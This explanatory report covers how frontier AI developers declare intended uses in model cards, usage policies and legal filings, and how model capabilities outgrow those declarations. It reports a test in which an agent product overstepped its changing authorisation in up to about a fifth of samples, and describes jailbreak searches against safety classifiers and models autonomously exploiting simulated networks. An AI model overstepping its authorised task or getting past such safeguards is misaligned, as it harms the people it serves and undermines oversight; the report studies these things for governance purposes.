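# Declared intended use for frontier AI models, and what to do when capabilities outgrow it

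## What is a declared intended use, and why do rules rest on it?

A declared intended use is a developer's statement of what a product is for, who should use it and under what conditions. Manufacturers of power tools and medical devices have long written such statements, and AI developers now do too, often in a model card, the document they publish with a new model to describe it. Both the European Union's AI Act and the law on medical devices attach consequences to the wording.

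Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, fit this practice badly. A chatbot's model can draft a lease, debug a program and comment on a photograph of a rash, though its developer may not have planned specifically for any of these tasks. People discover some of its abilities only after release, and customers keep finding new uses for it. A declaration is stale when it no longer matches what the model can do or how people use it, and the harm this causes depends on how much relies on the declaration.

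### The reasoning behind product safety rules

Safety engineers judge a product's risk for a particular use, by particular people, in a particular setting, because nobody can test whether a product is safe in the abstract. For example, it is reasonable to sell a bread knife to a cook but not to put the same knife in a toy box.

*Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, gives a standard statement of the method. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, issued it for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The assessor first identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, then the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, and only then looks for hazards. The assessor then estimates the risk from each hazard, and if a risk is not tolerable, the product is changed until it is. Without the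 first steps, the assessor could not estimate a probability, because how often a knife cuts someone depends on who is holding it and why.

A manufacturer gains less from careful wording than one might expect. The guide defines intended use as use in accordance with the information supplied with the product or, if there is none, with "generally understood patterns of usage", so a product has an intended use even if the manufacturer states none. Written warnings also come last among the remedies, after safer design and guards, because people may not follow them.

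The AI Act applies much the same method to high-risk AI systems, which are heavily regulated and usually fall into that category because of their intended purpose, such as biometric identification or law enforcement. Under Article 9, the company behind such a system must identify the risks of using it for its intended purpose and estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Article 3 defines "performance" as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose. The statement of intended purpose therefore determines which rules apply, what the company tests, what score counts as a pass and which warnings the instructions include. The high-risk rules do not yet apply. They start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated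 products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026.

Building rules this way is arguably fair, because a manufacturer can design only for uses it can anticipate. Article 9 also limits the duty to risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The weakness is that the company's duties depend on a declaration it writes itself, which gives it a strong incentive to define the use narrowly in the manual while advertising the product for broader uses.

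### Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse

The AI Act's definitions partly close that gap. Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends for its system, along with the setting and conditions that the provider specifies for it. The evidence for it is the instructions for use, the promotional and sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation.

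Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". "Misuse" need not imply bad intent. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists a closely related definition with a note that the misuse can be intentional or unintentional.

Suppose a phone app identifies garden plants from photographs, and its maker describes it everywhere as help for amateur gardeners. A gardener who photographs a weed in a flower bed is using the app for its intended purpose. A walker who photographs wild berries to decide whether to eat them is outside that purpose, but anyone selling the app could predict that somebody will try this, so it is reasonably foreseeable misuse. If an analyst uses the app to look for camouflage nets in aerial photographs, that use probably fits neither definition.

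Now suppose the company runs an advertisement showing a basket of freshly picked berries. Foraging has arguably become part of the intended purpose, even though the software and its instructions have not changed.

### Capability, declared use, permitted use and actual use

Arguments about intended use often go wrong because the participants are talking about different things. Capability is what a model can do, whether or not anyone has noticed. Declared use is what the developer says the model is for. Permitted use is what the developer allows. For AI products, this is recorded mainly in the usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do. Actual use is what people do with the model.

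Capability, declared use, permission and actual use all differ in an example from *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an article by the journalist Luca Bertuzzi on the site CEE Legal Matters. Suppose Microsoft's usage policy forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its general-purpose assistant, but a customer's employee screens CVs with it anyway. Copilot is capable of the task, but Microsoft has forbidden it. The declared use is general assistance, which neither names recruitment nor clearly excludes it. The actual use is recruitment, and the employer's management may not know about it.

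Lawyers disagree about how far permitting a use shows that a provider intends it. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance told Bertuzzi that a provider could distinguish designing a system for a high-risk use from merely not preventing one. Regulators might answer that a company which lists such a use as acceptable has adopted it as a function of the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lean towards the regulators' view, because they include usage policies and terms of service among the documents that show how a provider presents its system. The draft is not binding, but if its approach survives, permitted use will be evidence of intended purpose in EU law, though the two will remain distinct.

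### Models and systems, providers and deployers

Both of the AI Act's definitions concern an "AI system", and neither mentions a model. The distinction between the two is less settled than this wording suggests. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Similarly, under Recital 97 of the AI Act, models are essential components of systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. On this view, ChatGPT is a system and GPT-3.5,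 which once powered it, is a model.

Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether to act on the model or the system built on it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added at the system level had led the model to produce the material. In a harder case, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data in GPT-3.5's training set, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. That remedy applied to the system, and the data may have remained in the model.

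A company can build its declared intended use into a system through the interface, the filters and the standing instructions it gives the model. Few of those limits remain when another company puts the model alone into a different product.

The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. Under Article 3(3), a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity such as asking a chatbot for a recipe at home. Suppose one firm trains a model, a second firm builds a recruitment tool on it, and a bank uses the tool to sort job applicants. The first firm is the provider of the model, the second is the provider of the system,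 and the bank is the deployer. The second firm defines the tool's intended purpose, but the bank controls its actual use, and the firm that trained the model may see little of either.

### "General assistance" as a purpose

The scheme works best for software that does one job. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that such software is easier to test. The developer of a task-specific system, such as a credit-scoring tool, has a task with known right answers. They hold back some of the data during training, then compare the system's predictions for that data with the recorded outcomes. The target is obvious, the range of inputs is bounded, and another evaluator can repeat the test.

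A general-purpose model learns by predicting missing pieces of text, but customers don't buy it for that. Evaluators therefore use benchmarks of broad abilities such as reasoning or language understanding, though Wang and colleagues regard the link between those scores and performance on real tasks as often "quite tenuous". A provider that declares its product to be for "general assistance" describes it accurately, but gives testers almost no basis for deciding what to measure or what threshold to apply.

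A vague intended purpose also makes the definition of foreseeable misuse vague. Foreseeable misuse is any predictable use outside the intended purpose, so if the purpose covers nearly everything, almost nothing counts as misuse. In practice, the list of prohibited uses in a usage policy rules out far more uses than the statement of purpose does.

It also becomes hard to say when the product has changed. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) reads the AI Act as a theory of when an updated system is still the same system. The assessment before release sets a baseline of intended purpose and requirements for proper functioning, and the provider compares later versions against it. If a version departs far enough from that baseline in ways that weren't planned, the Act calls the change a substantial modification, and the system legally becomes a new one that needs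 a new assessment.

Ferrario's example of the problem is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older patients, the provider retrains it on new data for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its results. Accuracy holds steady, and the provider insists that nothing essential has changed, but many clinicians want a full reassessment. Even if the two sides never agree, they can argue about the same thing because everybody knows what the system was for and what it had to do well.

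A general assistant might answer questions about cooking and code one year, then run programs unattended and work through a project over several days the next. The same comparison of purposes would find no change, because both versions fit "general assistance". The Act has a second trigger, a change that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, but several of those requirements refer to the intended purpose. Ferrario concedes that equating a system's function with its intended purpose "requires some care" for generative systems such as large language models, and recommends more precise and testable statements of purpose.

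That recommendation seems right for systems. A company can sell one model as a coding tool, a tutor and a customer service agent, with a separate, testable declaration for each. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission similarly asks providers to describe a system's functions with no ambiguity about scope, and would treat a broad, unrestricted presentation as covering high-risk uses. But narrow declarations do not limit what the shared model can do, and the AI Act's legislators did not rely on intended purpose for such models. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

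### Two ways for a declaration to go stale

A declaration can become outdated because the capability changed or because the use changed, and these can happen independently. If the maker of the plant app installs a more powerful model that can also recognise skin conditions, the app has outgrown its description, even if customers still photograph only roses. If a foraging club starts using the old version, the description is out of date even though the software has not changed. With frontier models, the capability can also change in practice when outsiders find a better way to prompt an unaltered model.

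A developer can test for new capabilities before customers find them. Evidence of new uses comes from usage logs, complaints and incident reports, and deployers hold much of that information. Article 9 partly addresses this by also requiring providers of high-risk systems to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring data collected after release.

A change in how customers use a product does not change its legal intended purpose, which is defined by what the provider wrote and said. If every user of the plant app were a forager, its intended purpose would still be identifying garden plants, and foraging would be a foreseeable misuse. Under Guide 51, ordinary patterns of use count, but only where the supplier has provided no information.

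One recent EU rule covers what an AI system can foreseeably produce as well as its declared use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by marketing a system with that intended purpose. A provider also breaks it, even if it calls the product a photo editor, when the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design, training or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification.

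## What do frontier developers declare, and where is it recorded?

Researchers began declaring intended uses for AI models several years before any legislature required it. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a one- or two-page record with it. One of their reasons was that commercial face recognition systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. People discovered this only after companies had put the systems to use, because the documentation contained little information about how well a model worked or for whom.

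### The model card

A model card in the style of Mitchell and colleagues reports test results separately by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. It also has a section on intended use, which helps readers interpret the results, since the groups and conditions that matter depend on how the model will be used.

The intended use section of a model card has three fields. "Primary intended uses" covers the tasks the developer had in mind, from recognising plants of the Pacific Northwest to labelling images in general. "Primary intended users" might be hobbyists or businesses, and gives readers a hint of how varied an input the model can handle. "Out-of-scope uses" covers things people might wrongly try. Mitchell and colleagues based this field on the warning labels on food and toys. In one of their examples, the card for a classifier that works only on black-and-white pictures directs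 people with colour pictures to a different model.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" defines intended use as "use cases that were envisioned during development". A card that follows this definition records what the developer planned at the time, so it can remain accurate as history long after it stops describing what people do with the model. The proposed card also includes the model's version and date, so a reader can tell which release it describes.

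*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still uses a template with the same three fields, adapted to general models. The card's writer has to state whether the model is for specific tasks or general use, describe the expertise its users should have, and list likely misuses.

Frontier developers also publish system cards, which cover both the model and the product around it, including its safeguards. These are much longer than two pages, and most of the extra length describes safety tests.

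### What the leading developers wrote in 2026

Anthropic publishes a short summary of each of its models in its Transparency Hub. The October 2026 version (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, as "built for high-volume work like summarization, subagents, and browser use". (A subagent is a copy of a model that does part of a larger job for another model.) It describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as strongest at well-defined everyday tasks, fixing bugs and making documents, slides and spreadsheets. It calls Claude Opus 5.5, the most capable of the three, "our new leading model" and adds only that early testers saw large improvements on their most complex work, so a buyer could not learn from it what the model is for. Under "Acceptable Uses", all three entries read "See our Usage Policy".

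Google's cards have a heading for intended usage, and the statements under it also get vaguer as the models get more general. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes a model for generating and editing video. For Gemini Robotics-ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) lists visual, spatial and temporal reasoning for robots, and detecting whether a robot has succeeded at its task. A tester could use either description. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* covers a general model, and recommends it for applications that need "agentic performance", "advanced coding", long context or multimodal understanding, and "algorithmic development". These are mostly abilities, and the list doesn't show whether Google had settings such as hospitals or schools in mind.

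These statements are vague even though developers are interested in the subject. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was giving more information than before, including on intended uses, in the hope of helping developers build more responsible products. The statements may be vague simply because nobody can be much more specific about a model that customers will use for nearly everything.

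Google's model cards often refer elsewhere for acceptable use. The Omni Flash card refers to a company-wide Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers to the card of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, and the robotics card refers to that of Gemini 3.5 Flash. This saves repetition, but if Google edits the older card, the terms for the newer model also change, and a reader who has only the newer card will not notice. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index page, helps a little by listing when the company last published or updated most of its cards.

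OpenAI states its models' purposes mainly in launch announcements. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* quotes a company statement that the model combines better computer use with training for professional environments "to help tackle complex work". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a safety overview, which reports that the model is OpenAI's first to reach the "Critical" level on the company's scale of hacking ability.

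The same card shows how quickly a developer can add a use. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026 and on 29 September added an appendix on "dots", a new product that runs on the same model. OpenAI describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, takes care of recurring work, and follows up by email, text message and Slack. The description doesn't rule out any use, but OpenAI did run new tests for the product. In one, a dot had to complete a series of tasks while what it was authorised to do kept changing. When the testers increased the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of samples in which the dot moderately overstepped its task rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. They saw no severe breaches. Tests of the model on short, separate tasks would probably have missed this increase, which is a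 good argument for recording uses product by product.

Open-weight developers, who let anyone download a model's trained parameters, cannot close a user's account, so the documents that accompany the download matter more. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has published a usage policy, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that neither the Qwen model cards nor their licences mention it. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights to use, change and pass on the model. A person who downloads one therefore sees broad permissions and no restrictions unless they search Alibaba's website.

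DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, releases its main models under its own licence, which lists use restrictions. Its distilled models, smaller models trained on the main models' outputs, carry the permissive MIT licence together with the licence of whatever model they started from. A distilled model's permitted uses can therefore be quite different from those of the main model.

### The usage policy as the working declaration

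Closed developers use their usage policies for much of what the 2018 proposal assigned to the intended-use section, including testing. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 as a coding agent with 61 hacking-related requests that violate its usage policy and 61 sensitive requests that the policy permits, running each one ten times. The model refused 84.3% of the prohibited requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones. The testers used the policy to separate good answers from bad ones, which they could not have done with the phrase "high-volume work."

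The drawback is that one policy covers models with very different abilities. Anthropic treats all three models as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons. Opus 5.5 is considerably better than Haiku 5.5 at the biology needed for new weapons, so Anthropic gives it broader safeguards, which also block some legitimate research. A biologist choosing between the models would want to know this, but the summaries report it under the safety evaluations, and their entries for acceptable use are identical.

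These documents describe capability in far more detail than intended use. The reason is probably partly commercial, since a company gains little by announcing what its best model is not for. Capability is also easy to report because tests produce numbers.

### What California and the EU require

For several years, no law required any of this, and voluntary promises were not always kept on time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, as Fortune (2025) reported. The following spring, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson first told the magazine on 2 April that a card was on its way, and a week later there was still none. (Google's index now includes one, last updated in June 2025.)

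California has since turned part of that promise into a legal duty with SB 53, its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a company must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model, and again for a substantially modified one. The report must state:

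- the company's website, and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date, languages and types of output
- "the intended uses of the frontier model"
- "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of it

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A company can comply by putting all of this in a system card or model card.

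The section does not specify how detailed the intended uses must be. SB 53 covers only models designed for generality of output, so developers must state intended uses for models that were not designed for a particular use. A sentence like Anthropic's on Haiku 5.5 would very likely be enough, and "general assistance" might be too. The phrase "generally applicable" also seems to exclude terms that a developer agrees with a single customer.

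California also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks. A misleading description of what a model is for could be illegal only under another law, such as the rules on deceptive advertising.

OpenAI treats its Model Reports, the risk documents it prepares under the EU's Code of Practice, as its transparency reports for California. The chapter on these reports in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the results of risk assessments, the safeguards and when to update, but doesn't mention intended uses. This suggests that intended uses get less attention inside a company than risks and safeguards do. The omission doesn't show a breach, because OpenAI may state the uses in any document it publishes with the model.

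The EU requires more, but little of it has to be public. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare two sets of documents. The first is a technical file for regulators, with contents listed in Annex XI. According to the law firm Metaverse Law, it must include at least the tasks the model is designed to perform, the types of systems it can be integrated into, the acceptable use policies and information on training. The second is for companies that build on the model. Under Annex XII, it must also cover tasks, systems and acceptable use, along with practical matters such as how the model interacts with outside hardware and software.

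The item on systems has no counterpart in California, and it may be the most useful of the three. A model's provider cannot list every task customers will think of, but it can say whether it has prepared the model for use in products such as medical devices or recruitment tools. A firm that builds such a product can then rely on that information when it writes its own statement of intended purpose.

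The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that helps providers show they comply, combines both annexes in a single Model Documentation Form, which marks who receives each item. Regulators get their items only on request, and must state the legal basis and purpose of the request. Under intended uses, the provider can describe either the uses it intends or those it restricts or prohibits. A provider can therefore answer with a summary of its usage policy, in which case the EU's most detailed document on the subject may contain no description of what the model is for.

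Outsiders cannot easily check how providers have used that choice. OpenAI provides its EU documentation through a request form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*. Its public customer guidance, *EU AI Act*, refers customers to the usage policies for more on permitted uses. Article 53 also exempts many open-source models from both documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk, the Act's category for models with high-impact capabilities.

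### How complete the documents are

Three studies have measured what developers publish, mostly on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They check whether a document or section exists, but not whether its statements are true or current, so their figures are best read as an upper limit on the amount of useful documentation.

The largest study, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), covers all 1.86 million models that were on Hugging Face when the data was collected. About 67% had a model card. The median card was 238 words long, and the shortest had 11 characters. Many of these models are students' experiments or copies that nobody uses, so a missing card is often harmless.

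Developers routinely take an existing model and train it further, and others then do the same to the result. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 such descendants over five generations, counting compressed copies. Laufer and colleagues found that model cards became shorter over successive generations and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences moved from restrictive to permissive, sometimes departing from the original model's terms. The first developer's restrictions can therefore disappear after a few generations, even though the descendants may keep most of the original's abilities.

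Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the site as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy.

That last figure depends on how one treats Qwen, whose models made up 19.2% of the sample. Chae and colleagues left out Alibaba's policy because the cards and licences never mention it. If they had counted it, the share would have been about 40%. Their choice seems right for measuring what a downloader will see, but it means that part of the shortage comes from missing links to a policy that exists.

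They also counted safety-related keywords in the documentation. The count had almost no relation to a model's popularity within the 500, and a much stronger relation to which company made it. Keywords are a crude measure, because a card can mention biological weapons many times and still report no test. Even so, the result counts against the hope that user demand will improve documentation without rules.

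Chae and colleagues also found that about 61% of the 500 models use permissive open-source licences. Under the standard definition of open source, a licence cannot prohibit use in particular fields, such as surveillance. A developer who publishes a usage policy alongside an open-source licence has therefore, in effect, made two conflicting statements. Chae and colleagues expect that the licence will often prevail, partly because US courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to.

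Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, checked 100 model cards from Hugging Face for eleven kinds of information. They chose the cards to cover a range of model types and sizes. More than 90% described the model's architecture, but only about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. The second figure could easily be off by ten percentage points, because the sample was small and there is no sign that it was random, but an error of that size would not explain the gap between the two figures.

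They also found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. A human reader can cope with this, but anyone using software to monitor thousands of declarations for changes would first have to work out where each developer had put theirs.

In the same paper, Mamirov and colleagues scored the public documentation of 50 models, including closed ones, for completeness. Three language models judged each item by majority vote. Frontier developers such as Anthropic and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Intended use counted for only 10% of the total, compared with 45% for critical risks and safety evaluation together, so a developer could omit intended use entirely and still score 90%. Mamirov and colleagues also claim that developers rarely update documents after major changes in capability. This would be the most important finding for this subject,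 but the study was not designed to measure it, since it looked at each document only once.

### Government registers

A register can solve some of these problems because the authority that runs it chooses the fields and can require updates. The EU and China have each created a register that records a purpose.

Article 49 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system on the Act's list of sensitive uses to register it in an EU database before putting it on the market. Under Annex VIII, the entry must give the system's name and status, such as on the market or recalled, and describe its intended purpose, the functions it supports, and briefly, the data it uses and how it works. Most entries must also include the instructions for use. Much of the database will be open to the public, but entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and critical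 infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. Public authorities that deploy a high-risk system must also register their use, so for the public sector the database will show actual use next to the declared purpose.

Providers must keep their entries up to date, but Annex VIII sets no deadline in days. It also doesn't require an entry for a general-purpose model as such, so a frontier model will appear, if at all, as a component of another system, such as one for recruitment or credit scoring.

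The database also covers systems in sensitive areas that the provider considers not to be high-risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The provider must state the intended purpose and briefly explain why the exemption applies. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed abolishing this duty in a simplification package, but Parliament and the member states' governments restored it during negotiations on the 2026 amendments. Restoring it was probably the better choice for detecting stale declarations, because these providers avoid the high-risk rules through how they describe their own products, and a public entry lets others dispute the description. The amendments' larger practical effect is delay, since there is little to register until the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

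China's system is older and has a firm deadline. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under Article 24, a provider must file within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the provider's name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the provider proposes to make public. The provider has ten working days to amend the filing if the information changes, and twenty to cancel it if the service closes.

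The 2023 interim measures on generative AI extended this procedure to chatbots and similar services with the same kind of influence, and added a security assessment. Article 10 of the measures requires providers to specify and publish the people, occasions and uses for which their service is suitable, which is closer to the fields Mitchell and colleagues proposed than any American or European rule. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes lists of filed algorithms for synthetic content that include each algorithm's main purpose. Its lists of generative AI services give little more than the name of the model, the company and the date.

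The ten-day deadline starts when the filed information changes. If a company moves its chatbot from customer service into medical advice, the field of application has changed and the company has to amend the filing. If an update makes the chatbot much better at chemistry but its form and field stay the same, the rule arguably requires nothing, unless the change makes the self-assessment report wrong.

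Proposed national model registries would record more about capability. In *AI Model Registries* (2024), Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser, Deric Cheng and Gillian Hadfield recommend that governments register frontier models themselves, whatever products they end up in. They list a model's architecture, size, training data and training computing power among the key information to record, and they consider adding evaluation results. Most of these facts describe how the developer made the model, so they stay true when customers find new uses for it, but they are only a rough guide to what it can do. Evaluation results are a better guide, but they can go out of date as testers learn to get more out of the same model.

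The proposal would enforce registration mainly by requiring third parties to use only registered models, with fines as a secondary measure. A bank or hospital would then have to check the register before building anything on a model, and an unregistered developer would lose customers even if no regulator inspected it.

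## How do a model's capabilities and uses outgrow its declaration?

A declaration can fall behind in at least five ways. Training can give a model abilities its developer did not aim for. After release, people can find better prompts for it. They can also give it tools, further training or more computing time. The developer can release a new version under an old product name. Users can also use an unchanged model for work the declaration leaves out or warns against.

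### Abilities that training did not target

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is probably the best-documented recent case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a "striking leap" in hacking skill over earlier models. In Anthropic's tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's red team, which looks for dangerous abilities, wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model to do this and called the skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

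The explanation is plausible because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as repairing one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sees a similar but broader trend, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. However, outsiders cannot check the explanation for Mythos Preview because Anthropic has not published the training data. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. The red team's wording is more careful and does not rule out some security exercises among the coding data.

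Anthropic responded by declaring an unusually narrow use. Its staff had begun using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Six weeks later, Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, under its general usage policy and additional terms that restricted them to cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's own safety policy did not require the restriction, so another company with the same test results could have decided differently.

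On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users. Both use the same underlying model, but separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and expected them to be triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

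The declared use of Fable 5 therefore depends on whether the classifiers work. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method for defeating the safeguards, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. When Anthropic brought the model back after US export controls forced it offline in June, it added a classifier that blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 gives attackers no unique help because of its safeguards. If so, a public product can have a much narrower range of abilities than the model inside it, and the developer can widen or narrow that range without retraining the model.

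Anthropic's launch announcement describes a second unplanned ability. Researchers asked several AI models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using unpublished data on viruses that deliver gene therapies. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but they beat sophisticated models built specifically for work on proteins. Anthropic learned about this ability only because someone tested for it. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, which is one reason Fable 5 passes most biology questions to the older model.

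### Successive models on the UK's test networks

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best.

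AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the hardest, which has stronger security controls. In earlier ranges, the designers had planted a weak path for models to find, but they left none in Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took five months to design, build and secure, and gives these figures for three OpenAI models:

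| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and nobody actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access than the designers intended. The figures therefore describe what the models can do, which is much more than a member of the public would get from the finished product. Even so, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the people who built the range had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

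OpenAI was better prepared. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI's public statement of the model's purpose was much less informative, promising help with "complex work", which would have described GPT-5.6 Sol just as well.

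### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If abilities grew smoothly and predictably, a developer could write a declaration that allowed for the next model's abilities. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities grow this way.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers, but scores rose sharply at around 13 billion parameters. The paper reports similar jumps on dozens of other tasks.

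Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often came from the way researchers scored answers. An exact-match test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. A model that gets steadily better at each digit will therefore score near zero for a long time and then improve quickly. When they rescored the arithmetic answers with a measure that gave partial credit, the curve became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice score that is also all-or-nothing.

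Suppose a hacking attack takes 32 steps, a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is *p* to the power of 32. If *p* rises from 90% to 98%, that chance rises from about 3% to about 52%. This is only a rough approximation because real attackers can retry a failed step, but the results from The Last Ones look similar. The average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22, while the number of complete attacks rose from none to three in ten.

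A test with tasks of mixed difficulty also shows a less dramatic improvement in OpenAI's models than Zero Energy does. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. These gains are large for one change of model, but far smaller than a jump from never succeeding to always succeeding.

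Later research does not fully support either side. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted results against how well each model predicts text instead of against its size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until text prediction reached a certain quality and then improved, even under measures that gave partial credit. So scoring does not explain every jump. But in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed that some jumps can be forecast. They trained small models further on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when it would appear in models without the extra training. In some cases, the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation.

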